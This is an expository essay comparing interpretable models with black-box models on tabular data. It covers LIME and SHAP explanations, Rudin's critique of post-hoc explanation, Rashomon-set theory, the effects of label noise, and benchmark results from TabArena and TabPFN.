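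London's comparison is persuasive, but it requires stronger evidence than accuracy on a test set. Doctors can justify lithium because trials have compared patients who took it with patients who didn't. A high AUC on old records shows that a model would have predicted past patients' outcomes, but not that using it would help new patients. The physician David Naylor, who appears with Hinton in the University of Toronto article, thinks that most medical AI tools are "not reasonably subject to the same type of testing" as treatments, though he wants developers to validate them and assess their impact. Anyone who accepts Naylor's position can draw much less support from London's examples.

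Babic and colleagues took a stricter position in a 2021 article in *Science*, discussed in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), favoring clinical trials for high-risk uses of AI. A successful trial would give a black box roughly the same support as lithium has. A trial of the pneumonia network might also have revealed the asthma problem that Caruana's doctors found on a graph, but only after some patients with asthma had gone home and become sicker.

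*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* also objects that medical care involves relations between people as well as cures. A doctor who relies on a black box may be unable to answer patients' questions about their treatment. Lithium is different because a psychiatrist who can't say exactly how the drug works can still explain why she is giving it to this patient, by pointing to the diagnosis and to how similar patients fared. A black box doesn't give the doctor a reason for treating this particular patient.

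### How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

Post-hoc explanations are meant to avoid the choice between accuracy and understanding. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for producing them, work on any model because they require only running it on inputs and recording its outputs.

To explain why a credit model rated an applicant high-risk, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, for example with a higher income or fewer late payments. It runs the black box on each copy and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the real application. LIME then presents the simple model's coefficients as the explanation.

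These weights can be misleading further from the applicant. Suppose a model gives a 10 percent risk to anyone who uses up to half of their available credit, and adds one percentage point of risk for every point of credit use above that. An applicant who uses 60 percent has a risk of 20 percent. Near this applicant, LIME correctly estimates that each point of credit use adds one point of risk. A typical borrower who uses 30 percent has a risk of 10 percent, so the real difference between the two is 10 points, but extending LIME's line to the typical borrower would make it 30.

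SHAP's averages over the possible orders of adding features are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To calculate a prediction without some feature, SHAP fills in that feature with values from other people in the data and averages the results. Here are invented predictions for an applicant with high credit use and a recent late payment:

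| Features included | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| High credit use only | 20% |
| Late payment only | 25% |
| Both | 55% |

If credit use comes first, it raises the risk from 10 to 20 percent, or 10 points. If it comes after the late payment, it raises the risk from 25 to 55 percent, or 30 points. Its Shapley value is the average, 20 points. The late payment adds 15 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, so its value is 25 points. The two values add up to 45 points, the difference between the starting risk of 10 percent and the applicant's 55 percent.

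The 23 features in the home equity data can be included or left out in more than eight million combinations. Software therefore relies on sampling, or on shortcuts that exploit the structure of decision trees.

Much of this applicant's risk comes from having both high credit use and a late payment. High credit use alone adds 10 points and a late payment alone adds 15, but the combination adds another 20, which SHAP divides equally between them. Nobody could see this from the final values of 20 and 25, because a simpler model that always adds 20 points for high credit use and 25 for a late payment would get the same values. If she had paid on time, her risk would be 30 percent under the simpler model but 20 percent under the black box, so she can't learn from her SHAP values how much paying on time would help.

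### Why every explanation is wrong somewhere

Rudin argues that this kind of problem is unavoidable. If an explanation matched the black box in every case, it could replace the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and usually nobody knows which one.

SHAP's sums are exact only for the case being explained. Rudin adds that even an explanation whose outputs closely match the model's may use different features. She thinks ProPublica overlooked this when it analyzed COMPAS. Its journalists fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model can predict the scores partly from race even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin would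 rather call such approximations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

Explanations can also leave out too much to be useful. A common method for explaining image classifiers highlights the parts of a picture that affected the output. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the highlighted areas look essentially the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". The highlighting shows which parts of the picture the network uses but not how it uses them.

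Babic and colleagues agree with Rudin about explainable AI. They call its advantage "fool's gold" because the explanations it produces don't necessarily show how the model reached its output. But they would accept a black box that had passed a clinical trial, which Rudin would be much more reluctant to do.

Rudin's argument proves that explanations have errors, but not that the errors always matter. A bank's analysts might use SHAP to look for features that have far too much influence across thousands of loans, and they could still find them if a few explanations were wrong. Errors matter more when someone has to decide a single case. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes a "reconciliation problem", where a doctor disagrees with a system and can't rationally settle the disagreement because she can't follow its reasoning. An explanation that might be wrong for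 her patient doesn't help her much.

### Making explanations predict

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured how much of a black box explanations capture by trying to rebuild black boxes from their explanations. For SHAP, they averaged each feature's contributions across many training cases into a curve. They then predicted new cases by reading one value off each curve and adding up the values. They fitted only the overall level to the data, so any accuracy had to come from the explanations.

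They used 13 public tabular datasets and four kinds of black box: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. They repeated everything on 20 random splits into training and test data. These are the average AUCs for the eight datasets with yes/no outcomes:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of the four kinds) | 0.917 |
| GAM with smooth curves | 0.900 |
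| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin's position, although they say the results don't settle the debate. The GAM's AUC was 0.017 lower than the black boxes', and the SHAP curves gave nearly as much information as the GAM. On this view, a lender can have the black box's accuracy and lose little of the understanding that a GAM would provide.

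But the result also supports Rudin's objection. A GAM adds up one curve per feature, so Selbæk and Hammer turned each explanation into a GAM by adding up its curves. These GAMs were slightly less accurate than one trained directly on the outcomes. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black boxes' remaining lead to combinations of features, which no explanation of this form can show. The explanations therefore show only the part of the black box that a GAM could have replaced, and omit what makes it more accurate. Plots for pairs of features would recover some of what is missing, but an EBM also has terms for pairs, unlike the GAM in this study.

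The size of the gap is also uncertain. None of the eight datasets is about lending or bail. They include spam, wine quality and three medical datasets. Selbæk and Hammer excluded a credit dataset because most of its columns had only two values. The 0.917 figure is an average over four kinds of black box, so a team that picked the best one for each dataset might have done better. The test measures only how much information an explanation contains, so, as Selbæk and Hammer point out, an explanation that spread its information over forty features could score well and still be useless to a person.

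The researchers also checked how closely the rebuilt predictions followed the black boxes themselves. The SHAP curves accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, and the LIME curves accounted for 54 percent. LIME's figure rose to 76 percent when they rescaled its curves, which means that much of its error came from making effects look too small.

Different explanation methods often disagree about which features drove a prediction, and it's hard to tell which one is right. Selbæk and Hammer damaged some explanations and checked whether six measures of explanation quality scored the intact versions higher. Three of the measures, including their own, did so more than 95 percent of the time. But two others scored the damaged version higher about two thirds of the time. The sixth usually gave a higher score to an explanation in which the researchers had randomly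 reassigned each curve's values, so that a high income might get the effect of a low one. A lender who used one of the last three measures to choose between two conflicting explanations could easily pick the worse one.

### Whether readable models help their users

All of this assumes that people make good use of a model they can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the features and the same prediction.

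People who saw a transparent model with two features were better at working out what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely, and people who saw transparent models were worse at noticing and correcting the models' large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

The apartment experiments cast doubt on one argument for interpretable models. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate but more interpretable system may be better for patients' health, because the benefit depends on how doctors respond to it. As an invented example, suppose doctors are right 80 percent of the time on their own. If they follow a black box in 60 percent of cases, and it is right 95 percent of the time, they will be right 89 percent of the time overall. If they instead follow an interpretable model in 90 percent of cases, and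 it is right 92 percent of the time, they will be right about 91 percent of the time. But the interpretable model does better here only because doctors follow it more often, and the experiments found no such effect. Doctors might behave differently, since they know far more about medicine than most people know about apartment prices.

In the best examples of useful interpretability, the pneumonia and manhole projects, experts studied a whole model before anyone used it and had time to ask why a pattern was there. The apartment participants judged one case after another, so their results are more relevant to Rudin's suggestion that a judge with a transparent model could see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. The judge would have the information but might not notice this omission.

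A readable model also needs features that its users understand. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that rejects a loan because the applicant's "character" is too low. The external risk estimate in the home equity model has a similar problem. Rossberg and colleagues asked volunteers to rate how well they understood the features in two datasets, one on phone customers and one on smokers. The researchers then kept the five best-understood features out of the ten most predictive in each dataset. They report that accuracy remained high, but they haven't yet tested whether users understand the resulting explanations better.

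Members of the public seem to want interpretable AI, but they care more about accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants valued interpretability, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. When they had to choose, though, they put accuracy first, most strongly in those same situations. Most of them would presumably choose Hinton's AI surgeon. But like Hinton's followers, they were answering a question that assumed a trade-off. If an interpretable model is just as accurate, the same preferences favor it.

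## Why simple models can match complex ones on noisy data

Simple models kept up with complex ones on manhole, bail and credit data, but a few cases could be luck. Rudin and her collaborators have developed a theory of why they should also do so on many other tabular datasets. It starts from Breiman's observation that a dataset often has many different models with about the same minimum error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Breiman used the effect to argue that statisticians can't learn how the world works from one well-fitting model. Rudin thinks it also refutes his belief that simpler models are generally less accurate, because if a dataset has many good models, some of them are likely to be simple.

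### Rashomon sets

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the effect in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, using the home equity data from the FICO challenge. They trained several kinds of model, then scrambled one feature at a time and recorded how much each model's loss rose:

| Model | Test accuracy | Rise in loss, external risk estimate scrambled | Rise in loss, revolving credit use scrambled |
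|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 23% |
| Interpretable two-layer model | 73.8% | 1% | 0% |

The accuracies differ by less than they vary from one part of the test data to another. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72 percent. But the models rely on different features. Boosted trees rely on the external risk estimate, logistic regression relies on credit use, and the two-layer model (the points-based credit model described earlier) barely relies on either. These differences weaken the suspicion that the two-layer model owed its accuracy to the opaque external estimate. If it had, scrambling that estimate would have made the model much less accurate.

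The Rashomon set collects all such models from a given class F:

Rashomon set = all models f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

L(f) is model f's average loss on the training data, for example the share of cases it gets wrong. f* is the best model in the class, and ε is the extra loss the analyst will accept. If the best model is wrong 28 percent of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong at most 29 percent of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class.

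Good models are usually a tiny share of their class. Twenty yes/no features allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ different decision trees of depth four, and most of them predict badly. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that even large Rashomon sets make up only about 10⁻³⁷ percent of their class when five points of extra error are allowed. A dataset can therefore have an enormous number of good models, though picking at random would almost never find one.

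### The packing argument

In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) try to prove that a large Rashomon set contains simple models. They begin with an artificial case where the "simple" class is a random sample from a complex class of 100,000 models. If 1 percent of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for a 99 percent chance that the best model in the sample does about as well as the best of all 100,000. If only 0.1 percent are good, the sample has to contain 5,156.

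But at a ratio of 10⁻³⁷ percent, the sample would need more than 10³⁹ models. For the argument to work on real data, simple models have to be much better placed than a random sample, so Semenova and colleagues assume that every good complex model has a simple model close to it.

For yes/no predictions, we can measure the distance between two models by the share of cases on which they disagree. A ball of radius r around a model contains every model that disagrees with it on at most a share r of the cases. We then fit as many non-overlapping balls as possible inside the Rashomon set of the complex class. By assumption, the model at the center of each ball has a simple model within distance r. That simple model is inside the ball and therefore inside the Rashomon set, so it is accurate. Since the balls don't overlap, each one contains a different simple model, so if four balls fit, there are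 at least four simple and accurate models.

The size of the set determines how closely a simple model must approximate the best one. Two models that disagree on 2 percent of cases differ in error by at most two points. If ε is two points, a ball of radius 2 percent around the best model fits inside the set, so any simple model that agrees with the best one on at least 98 percent of cases qualifies. A wider set has room for larger balls, so the simple model can agree with the best one less often. The proof also requires the loss to change smoothly as the model changes, since otherwise two nearly identical models could have very different losses.

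The argument depends mostly on the assumption that simple models are close to complex ones, and that assumption can fail. Suppose that both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous. A model in which risk is linear in blood pressure must get one end wrong, so no such model is close to any of the good ones, however many good ones there are. A GAM can fit a curve that rises at both ends. Whether the argument applies therefore depends on which class of simple models the analyst has in mind.

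Rudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for trees, because trees can approximate any function and every boosted ensemble is equivalent to one deeper tree. But that tree may be far too deep to read. The approximation results that Semenova and colleagues list show that the number of regions a model needs can depend heavily on their shape. Ten constant values are enough to approximate any risk between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, provided each value can apply to a region of any shape. If the regions have to form a fixed grid, reducing the guaranteed error takes many more regions as the number of features grows. With 23 features, halving it takes 2²³, or about 8.4 million, times as many. Real tabular datasets usually need fewer regions than this worst case because only a few features matter, but somebody has to check that this is true of the data. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge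 that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

### How noise shrinks a lead

Label noise is variation in the outcome that the recorded features don't determine. Two borrowers with identical files may turn out differently because one of them loses her job. To see how this affects a comparison, suppose that chance flips each outcome with probability 0.3, and that a model would be wrong with probability e if there were no flips. The model now counts as wrong if it was wrong and the outcome didn't flip, or if it was right and the outcome did:

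measured error = 0.7e + 0.3(1 − e) = 0.3 + 0.4e

A complex model with a true error of 2 percent has a measured error of 30.8 percent. A simple model with a true error of 8 percent has a measured error of 33.2 percent. The complex model's lead shrinks from 6 points in true error to 2.4 points in measured error.

A lead of 2.4 points is also harder to detect. With 1,000 test cases, each model's measured error rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points and a 95 percent margin of about 2.9 points either way, which is more than the lead. Testing both models on the same cases helps, because where they agree, a flipped outcome changes both scores equally. The standard error of the difference is then between 0.8 and 1.0 points, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The lead is 2.4 to 3.1 standard errors, compared with 6 to 8 without noise. A careful analyst would probably still notice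 it, but it would be easy to miss.

More test cases would make the 2.4-point gap easier to detect but would not restore it to six. Whether the missing 3.6 points matter depends on where the noise comes from. If the flips reflect real events, such as lost jobs, the models' error rates in predicting what happens do differ by 2.4 points. If the flips are clerical errors, the simple model still misclassifies 8 percent of real patients or borrowers, and the bad records hide this. Equal accuracy on the test data is then weak evidence that the simple model is safe to use.

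Noise also makes it easier for the packing argument to hold. Each point of true error adds only 0.4 points of measured error, so if ε is two points, a simple model can disagree with the best one on 5 percent of cases, rather than 2 percent without noise, and still be in the Rashomon set.

### The path from noise to simplicity

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes another way noise can favor simple models, a four-step process that works through the analyst's choices.

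Noise first raises the variance of the loss. If a model is wrong with probability p, the variance of its loss on a single case is p(1 − p). For the complex model above, noise raises this variance about elevenfold, from 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 to 0.308 × 0.692 = 0.213.

Higher variance then makes training results a worse guide to new cases. Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − q, every model whose true error is close to the best satisfies

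true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) log(M/q) + √((2σ²/n) log(M/q))

where n is the number of training cases, M is the number of such models and σ² is the largest variance among them. Take 1,000 training cases, a million good models and q = 0.05, and suppose that the highest variance belongs to a model with a true error of 8 percent. The right-hand side is 6.1 points without noise and 9.8 points with it. Nobody can calculate this limit for a real problem, because M and σ² depend on data that the analyst doesn't have, but it shows why noisy data make overfitting more likely.

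In the third step, the analyst detects the overfitting with cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. The analyst then switches to a more restricted class of models, which loses some accuracy on the training data but gains accuracy on new cases. Semenova and colleagues simulated this choice by adding noise to four real datasets and using cross-validation to choose the depth of a CART tree. The chosen depth fell as the noise increased. In the same test with boosted trees, the best number of trees also fell.

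Finally, the restricted class has a higher share of good models. There are a huge number of ways to add another layer of questions to a tree, and most produce bad trees, so bad models multiply faster than good ones as the class grows. Semenova and colleagues prove this for decision trees under certain conditions and confirm it on 19 datasets, using trees of depth one to seven and linear models with one to four features. By the packing argument, the higher share makes it more likely that an even simpler class also contains a good model.

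They also tested whether noise enlarges the Rashomon set when the analyst doesn't change anything. On 12 datasets, they flipped up to 25 percent of the outcomes at random, repeated this 25 times at each noise level, and counted the good trees of depth four. On average, the count rose with noise. They acknowledge that this link rests mostly on experiments rather than tight proofs.

*Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, by Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), examines how simple trees and linear models can get, and shows that noise acts like an added penalty on complexity. In slides for the paper, Boner and colleagues list eight datasets on reoffending and credit default where trees with four to ten leaves match the accuracy of black-box models.

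### Objections to the theory

"Simpler" in these proofs means that the model comes from a smaller class, which doesn't guarantee that anyone can read it. If noise lowers the best number of boosted trees from 300 to 100, the smaller model is still a black box. Analysts can also reduce overfitting without simplifying the model. A random forest averages the predictions of many deep trees, which reduces variance but leaves the model opaque. So the third step shows that unrestrained complexity makes predictions worse when data are noisy, but the claim that a readable model will do as well still depends on the packing argument and on experiments.

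The reason to prefer simple models also weakens as datasets grow. In the example above, using 100,000 training cases instead of 1,000 would lower the limit from 9.8 points to 0.9, even with 30 percent noise. A hospital with a thousand patients has a strong reason to prefer a small model. A national lender with millions of loans has a much lower risk of overfitting and can use the extra data to learn complicated patterns, if there are any.

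A good simple model can also be hard to find, even when one is proven to exist. Finding the best small tree is NP-hard, and *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends such hardness results to trees that only have to come close to the smallest possible size. These results apply to worst cases, and practice has been more encouraging. For example, an optimising algorithm found the seven-leaf credit tree in 8.1 seconds.

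Algorithms can now list nearly all the good decision trees for a dataset, which are called its Rashomon set. Heile and colleagues' method, PRAXIS, considers each possible split, completes the tree below it with a fast method, and drops the split if the completed tree makes too many errors. It can miss a good tree when the fast completion is poor, but Heile and colleagues report that it regularly recovers almost the whole Rashomon set. Exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the number of features and the depth of the tree. PRAXIS avoids this exponential growth in the time it takes per tree found, though the list of trees may be very long.

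Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, show that easy problems can also produce large ratios, as noisy ones do. They studied what share of all straight-line classifiers separates two groups of cases with bell-shaped distributions nearly as well as possible. The share approaches 100 percent as the groups move apart and the problem becomes easy. It is lowest when the group averages are about two standard deviations apart, at roughly 36 percent with one feature and 18 percent with two. At that distance, the best classifier is wrong about 16 percent of the time if the groups are equally large.

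When the groups coincide completely, every classifier is equally useless, so all are "nearly the best". A large Rashomon ratio can therefore mean that a problem is easy or that no model can solve it, and simple models may be least likely to come close to the best on problems in between. Coupkova and Boutin also stress that the ratio depends on how one weights the models in an infinite class, a choice they call largely arbitrary.

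The most practically important objection is that noise depends on which features are recorded. Semenova and colleagues' examples of randomness in human outcomes include whether a person will get a new job and how their genes will interact with their diet, but a hospital could record genes and diet. Suppose a drug works only for patients with a certain gene variant, works for all of them, and 70 percent of patients have it. Any model will be wrong at least 30 percent of the time if the data has no column for the variant, and adding that column lets a single rule predict every case correctly.

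Here the richer data helped the simple model as much as any other. But if the drug's effect depended on how hundreds of variants combined, the new columns would remove the noise, and predicting the effect from them might require a complex model. The same could happen if a lender replaced a few credit summaries with every transaction in an applicant's bank account. A simple model that matches a complex one on the current 23 columns may therefore be less accurate than the complex one on richer data.

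### Noisy and non-noisy problems

Rudin argues that machine learning researchers long confused noisy problems with non-noisy ones. In a noisy problem, the outcome is partly random even when the features are known. She classes computer vision and language as non-noisy, meaning that the input determines the label. For example, the right answer for a photograph of a chair is always "chair". Researchers like her, who worked on noisy tabular data, saw one algorithm after another perform about equally well. She writes that neither she nor others knew at the time that neural networks and boosting could make a huge difference on non-noisy problems.

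Breiman's own results fit this distinction. His forests beat single trees by a wide margin on letter recognition, where the image determines the letter, but only barely on predicting diabetes. Rudin and colleagues add that a problem without noise can still be easy. Almost any method does well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the digits are so easy to tell apart. The difficult case for simple models is a complicated rule with no noise, where the Rashomon set can be extremely small.

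Noise does not help a simple model used as a post-hoc explanation, because the black box it tries to copy produces its outputs without any randomness. The same simple model may still predict actual loan defaults as well as the black box does, so a lender could replace its boosted trees with a small tree even if it had trouble explaining them with one.

Language fits Rudin's argument poorly. Language models predict the next word, which the preceding text rarely determines. "She put the book on the" could continue with "table", "shelf" or "floor". Large neural networks are still far better at this than simple models, because the relation between a text and its next word is complicated and there is an enormous amount of text to learn from. Simple models can match complex ones on noisy data only when the data are limited or the pattern underneath the noise is simple enough for them to capture.

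If Rudin is right, neural networks of any size should be no more accurate than a well-optimised GAM or small tree that uses the same columns, on tables with noisy outcomes such as default, rearrest or illness. She writes that they haven't made a dent on many noisy problems "because they can't". The theory supports a weaker claim, because noise of 30 percent still leaves 2.4 points of a six-point lead, which could be worth a lot of money to a large lender. The theory also assumes that an analyst chooses a model using one dataset. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many other tables, which provide information about which patterns are likely, so these models may be able to use more complexity than a small noisy table could support by itself.

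## How large the accuracy gap is on tabular data

A single project can't show whether interpretable models are generally as accurate as black boxes, because its authors choose both the dataset and the competing models. Benchmarks give better evidence because they run many algorithms on many datasets under the same rules. Since 2019, their results have become less favorable to interpretable models, mainly because black boxes have improved.

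### Early comparisons

In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that predicted medical outcomes with both logistic regression and machine learning. In the comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning had no advantage in AUC on average. It had a higher AUC only where the risk of bias was high, which fits Rudin's complaint about publishing incentives. But the median study had only about 1,250 patients, and small datasets favor simple models.

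*Tabular Data: Deep Learning Is Not All You Need* (Shwartz-Ziv and Armon, 2021) and *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared deep networks with boosted trees. According to the summary in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), the trees were often more accurate and needed less computing power or less tuning. But boosted trees are black boxes too, so these studies didn't show how interpretable models compare.

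Many of the datasets in such studies were also unsuitable. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Those they rejected included duplicates, artificial data, images converted into tables and datasets with fewer than 500 training rows. They kept only one of the 11 datasets used by Shwartz-Ziv and Armon, and 12 of the 47 used by Grinsztajn and colleagues.

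Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of GAM, a type of interpretable model, with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call this strong evidence against the presumed trade-off but point out that the study omits other kinds of interpretable model. "No strict trade-off" is a modest conclusion, because it would be true even if GAMs were slightly less accurate on most datasets, as long as they matched the other models on some.

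Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, counting four methods twice because they can predict both numbers and classes. They included no black box, so their results don't measure the accuracy gap. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently better than the others at predicting yes/no outcomes. Loan default, rearrest and most medical risks are yes/no outcomes, so an analyst predicting them should try several interpretable models before concluding that a black box is necessary.

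Billa and colleagues also report that methods that explicitly search for a sparse model took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

### Elo ratings

TabArena is now the most prominent benchmark for tabular data. Its first edition compared 16 kinds of model, including EBMs and linear models, on the 51 datasets Erickson and colleagues had kept. They ran most models with default settings and with 200 random alternatives, then used the best settings ("tuned") or a weighted combination of several ("tuned and ensembled").

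TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. Each model gets a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often one model will beat the other:

expected win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Here A and B are the two ratings. Equal ratings mean a win rate of 50 percent, and a lead of 400 points means a win rate of 91 percent, or odds of 10 to 1. Erickson and colleagues set the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1000.

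In their 2025 results, tuned and ensembled LightGBM, a popular version of boosted trees, had a rating of 1532, and the EBM had 1292. The gap is 240 points, and 240/400 is 0.6. Since 10^0.6 is about 4, LightGBM should win about four times for every EBM win, or 80 percent of the time. The last column of this table gives a measure of how far each model was from the best one:

| Model (tuned and ensembled) | Elo | Expected win rate against the EBM | Average distance from the best model |
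|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 83% | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 80% | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1489 | 76% | 7.6% |
| EBM | 1292 | – | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1201 | 37% | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 919 | 10% | 30.6% |

By 2025, neural networks had caught up with boosted trees, at least after heavy tuning and ensembling. EBMs were more accurate than random forests, which Breiman had graded A+ for prediction, but they were less accurate than the best black boxes about four times out of five.

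### From win rates to accuracy

Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much. Suppose one model orders 801 of every 1,000 pairs correctly and its rival orders 800, and that this happens on every dataset. The first model wins every comparison, so the gap in ratings could be enormous, even though hardly anyone would notice the difference in performance in practice.

The distance in the last column, which Erickson and colleagues call improvability, does account for the size of the differences in error. It is the percentage by which a model's error would fall by switching to the best model for that dataset, averaged over all datasets. For yes/no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. LightGBM has a higher Elo than CatBoost but is further from the best model on average, so it must win more often but lose by larger margins.

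These averages imply a rough AUC gap. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.800 on some dataset, its error is 0.200. If every model is also at its average distance from the best, the best model's error is 14.4 percent lower, or 0.171, which is an AUC of 0.829. LightGBM would have an AUC of 0.813, about 0.013 above the EBM. The linear model would have an AUC of 0.753, which is 0.060 below LightGBM, and switching to an EBM would close more than three quarters of that gap. Real datasets vary a lot around these averages, and some of the 51 involve predicting a number, where AUC doesn't apply.

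The gap also depends on how much work the analyst does. With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM were practically tied, with ratings of 1202 and 1206. The EBM was still a little less accurate on average, at 16.0 percent from the best model compared with 13.3 percent for LightGBM. By the same conversion, that is a gap of about 0.006 in AUC. CatBoost had a rating of 1432 with default settings and would beat the default EBM in about 79 percent of comparisons.

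TabArena's EBMs are harder to read than the ones doctors inspected in the pneumonia study. Erickson and colleagues fitted each setting eight times on different parts of the data and combined the results, and the ensembled version also mixes several settings. An analyst could average the curves but might have many more pairwise terms to inspect. The EBMs had a small advantage because the software didn't stop them at the one-hour time limit.

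The choice of datasets matters more for Rudin's claim. The 51 datasets include the home equity data from the FICO challenge and several others on loan default and illness. They also include some where the features probably determine the outcome much more closely, such as diamond prices and the detection of malicious phone apps. Complex models should have a larger advantage on those, so an average over all 51 could overstate the gap for lending or medicine.

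Erickson and colleagues also used each dataset as they found it, and they acknowledge that better features could change the ranking. Rudin's claim is about data that someone has already prepared well, as her team did in the manhole project. On the other hand, an EBM is one of the more complicated models that people call interpretable. TabArena's first edition had no rule lists, optimised small trees or whole-number scorecards, so it didn't test the models that a judge could memorise or a doctor could add up by hand.

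### How a tabular foundation model predicts

The black boxes in that table all learn from one dataset at a time, whereas a tabular foundation model also uses information from outside the dataset. Models in TabPFN, the best-known family, are neural networks that their developers have already trained on millions of artificial tables. A lender gives such a model a table of past loans with their outcomes, along with some new applications, and it outputs a probability of default for each application without changing its weights.

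To make an artificial table, a program first chooses a random mechanism, such as one in which age affects income, and income and debt together affect default. The program uses the mechanism to generate rows of data and hides some of the outcomes. The network receives the whole table and predicts the hidden outcomes, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. After millions of rounds, each with a new mechanism, the network has learned a general method for making predictions from a table.

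Baesens and colleagues describe this as an approximation of Bayesian inference. If the network learned perfectly, its prediction would be

P(default | applicant, table) = sum over all mechanisms of P(default | applicant, mechanism) × P(mechanism | table)

Suppose there were only two mechanisms and the program drew them equally often. The applicant's risk is 10 percent under the first and 40 percent under the second. If the lender's table is three times as likely under the second, its probability is 75 percent. The prediction is the weighted average, 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 40, or 32.5 percent. Training pushes the network's output towards this kind of average, although the network doesn't list mechanisms or calculate their probabilities.

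Many different mechanisms could have produced the data in a small table. Boosted trees have no information about which mechanisms are common, so they can easily mistake noise for a pattern. A network pretrained on artificial tables can discount patterns that were rare in its training, but this helps only if those tables resemble real ones. Baesens and colleagues warn that borrowers and defaults may behave quite differently from the mechanisms in the program that generated the tables, which would make predictions worse.

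Tabular foundation models have gone from handling 1,000 rows in the first TabPFN, in 2023, to a million in the 2026 versions. They are harder to understand than boosted trees, which an analyst can at least print out. TabPFN has no separate model for each dataset, because every prediction depends on both the lender's whole table and the network, which has 220 million parameters in the latest version. Its last step is roughly a weighted vote among past borrowers. An analyst could find out which borrowers carry the most weight for a given applicant, but not why they carry that weight.

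### TabPFN-3.5 and its maker

*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' September technical report on its own model, reports an Elo of 1866 on TabArena without any tuning, compared with 1404 for tuned and ensembled LightGBM. The 462-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 93 percent for TabPFN-3.5.

LightGBM's rating was 1532 a year earlier. Elo ratings depend on the opponents, and many stronger models had since joined the benchmark, so LightGBM's rating could fall without its predictions getting worse. For the same reason, the EBM's 2025 rating can't be compared directly with TabPFN-3.5's 2026 rating, and Prior Labs' tables include neither EBMs nor linear models. Still, LightGBM usually beats the EBM and TabPFN-3.5 nearly always beats LightGBM, so TabPFN-3.5 would very probably beat the EBM on most of these datasets.

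The accuracy gain is much less dramatic than the win rate. TabPFN-3.5's average distance from the best model is 7.0 percent, compared with 16.4 percent for LightGBM. By the same rough conversion as before, if LightGBM had an AUC of 0.800 on a dataset, TabPFN-3.5 would have about 0.820.

Percentages like these can also be misleading when a problem is nearly solved. Raising an AUC from 0.997 to 0.998 cuts the error by a third, but it puts only one more pair in every thousand in the right order. Prior Labs uses this point to explain why Google's rival model, TabFM, has a lower Elo than TabPFN-3.5 but a better average distance. Most of the difference in average distance comes from two datasets, on contaminated hazelnut spread and company bankruptcy, where the AUC is above 0.997.

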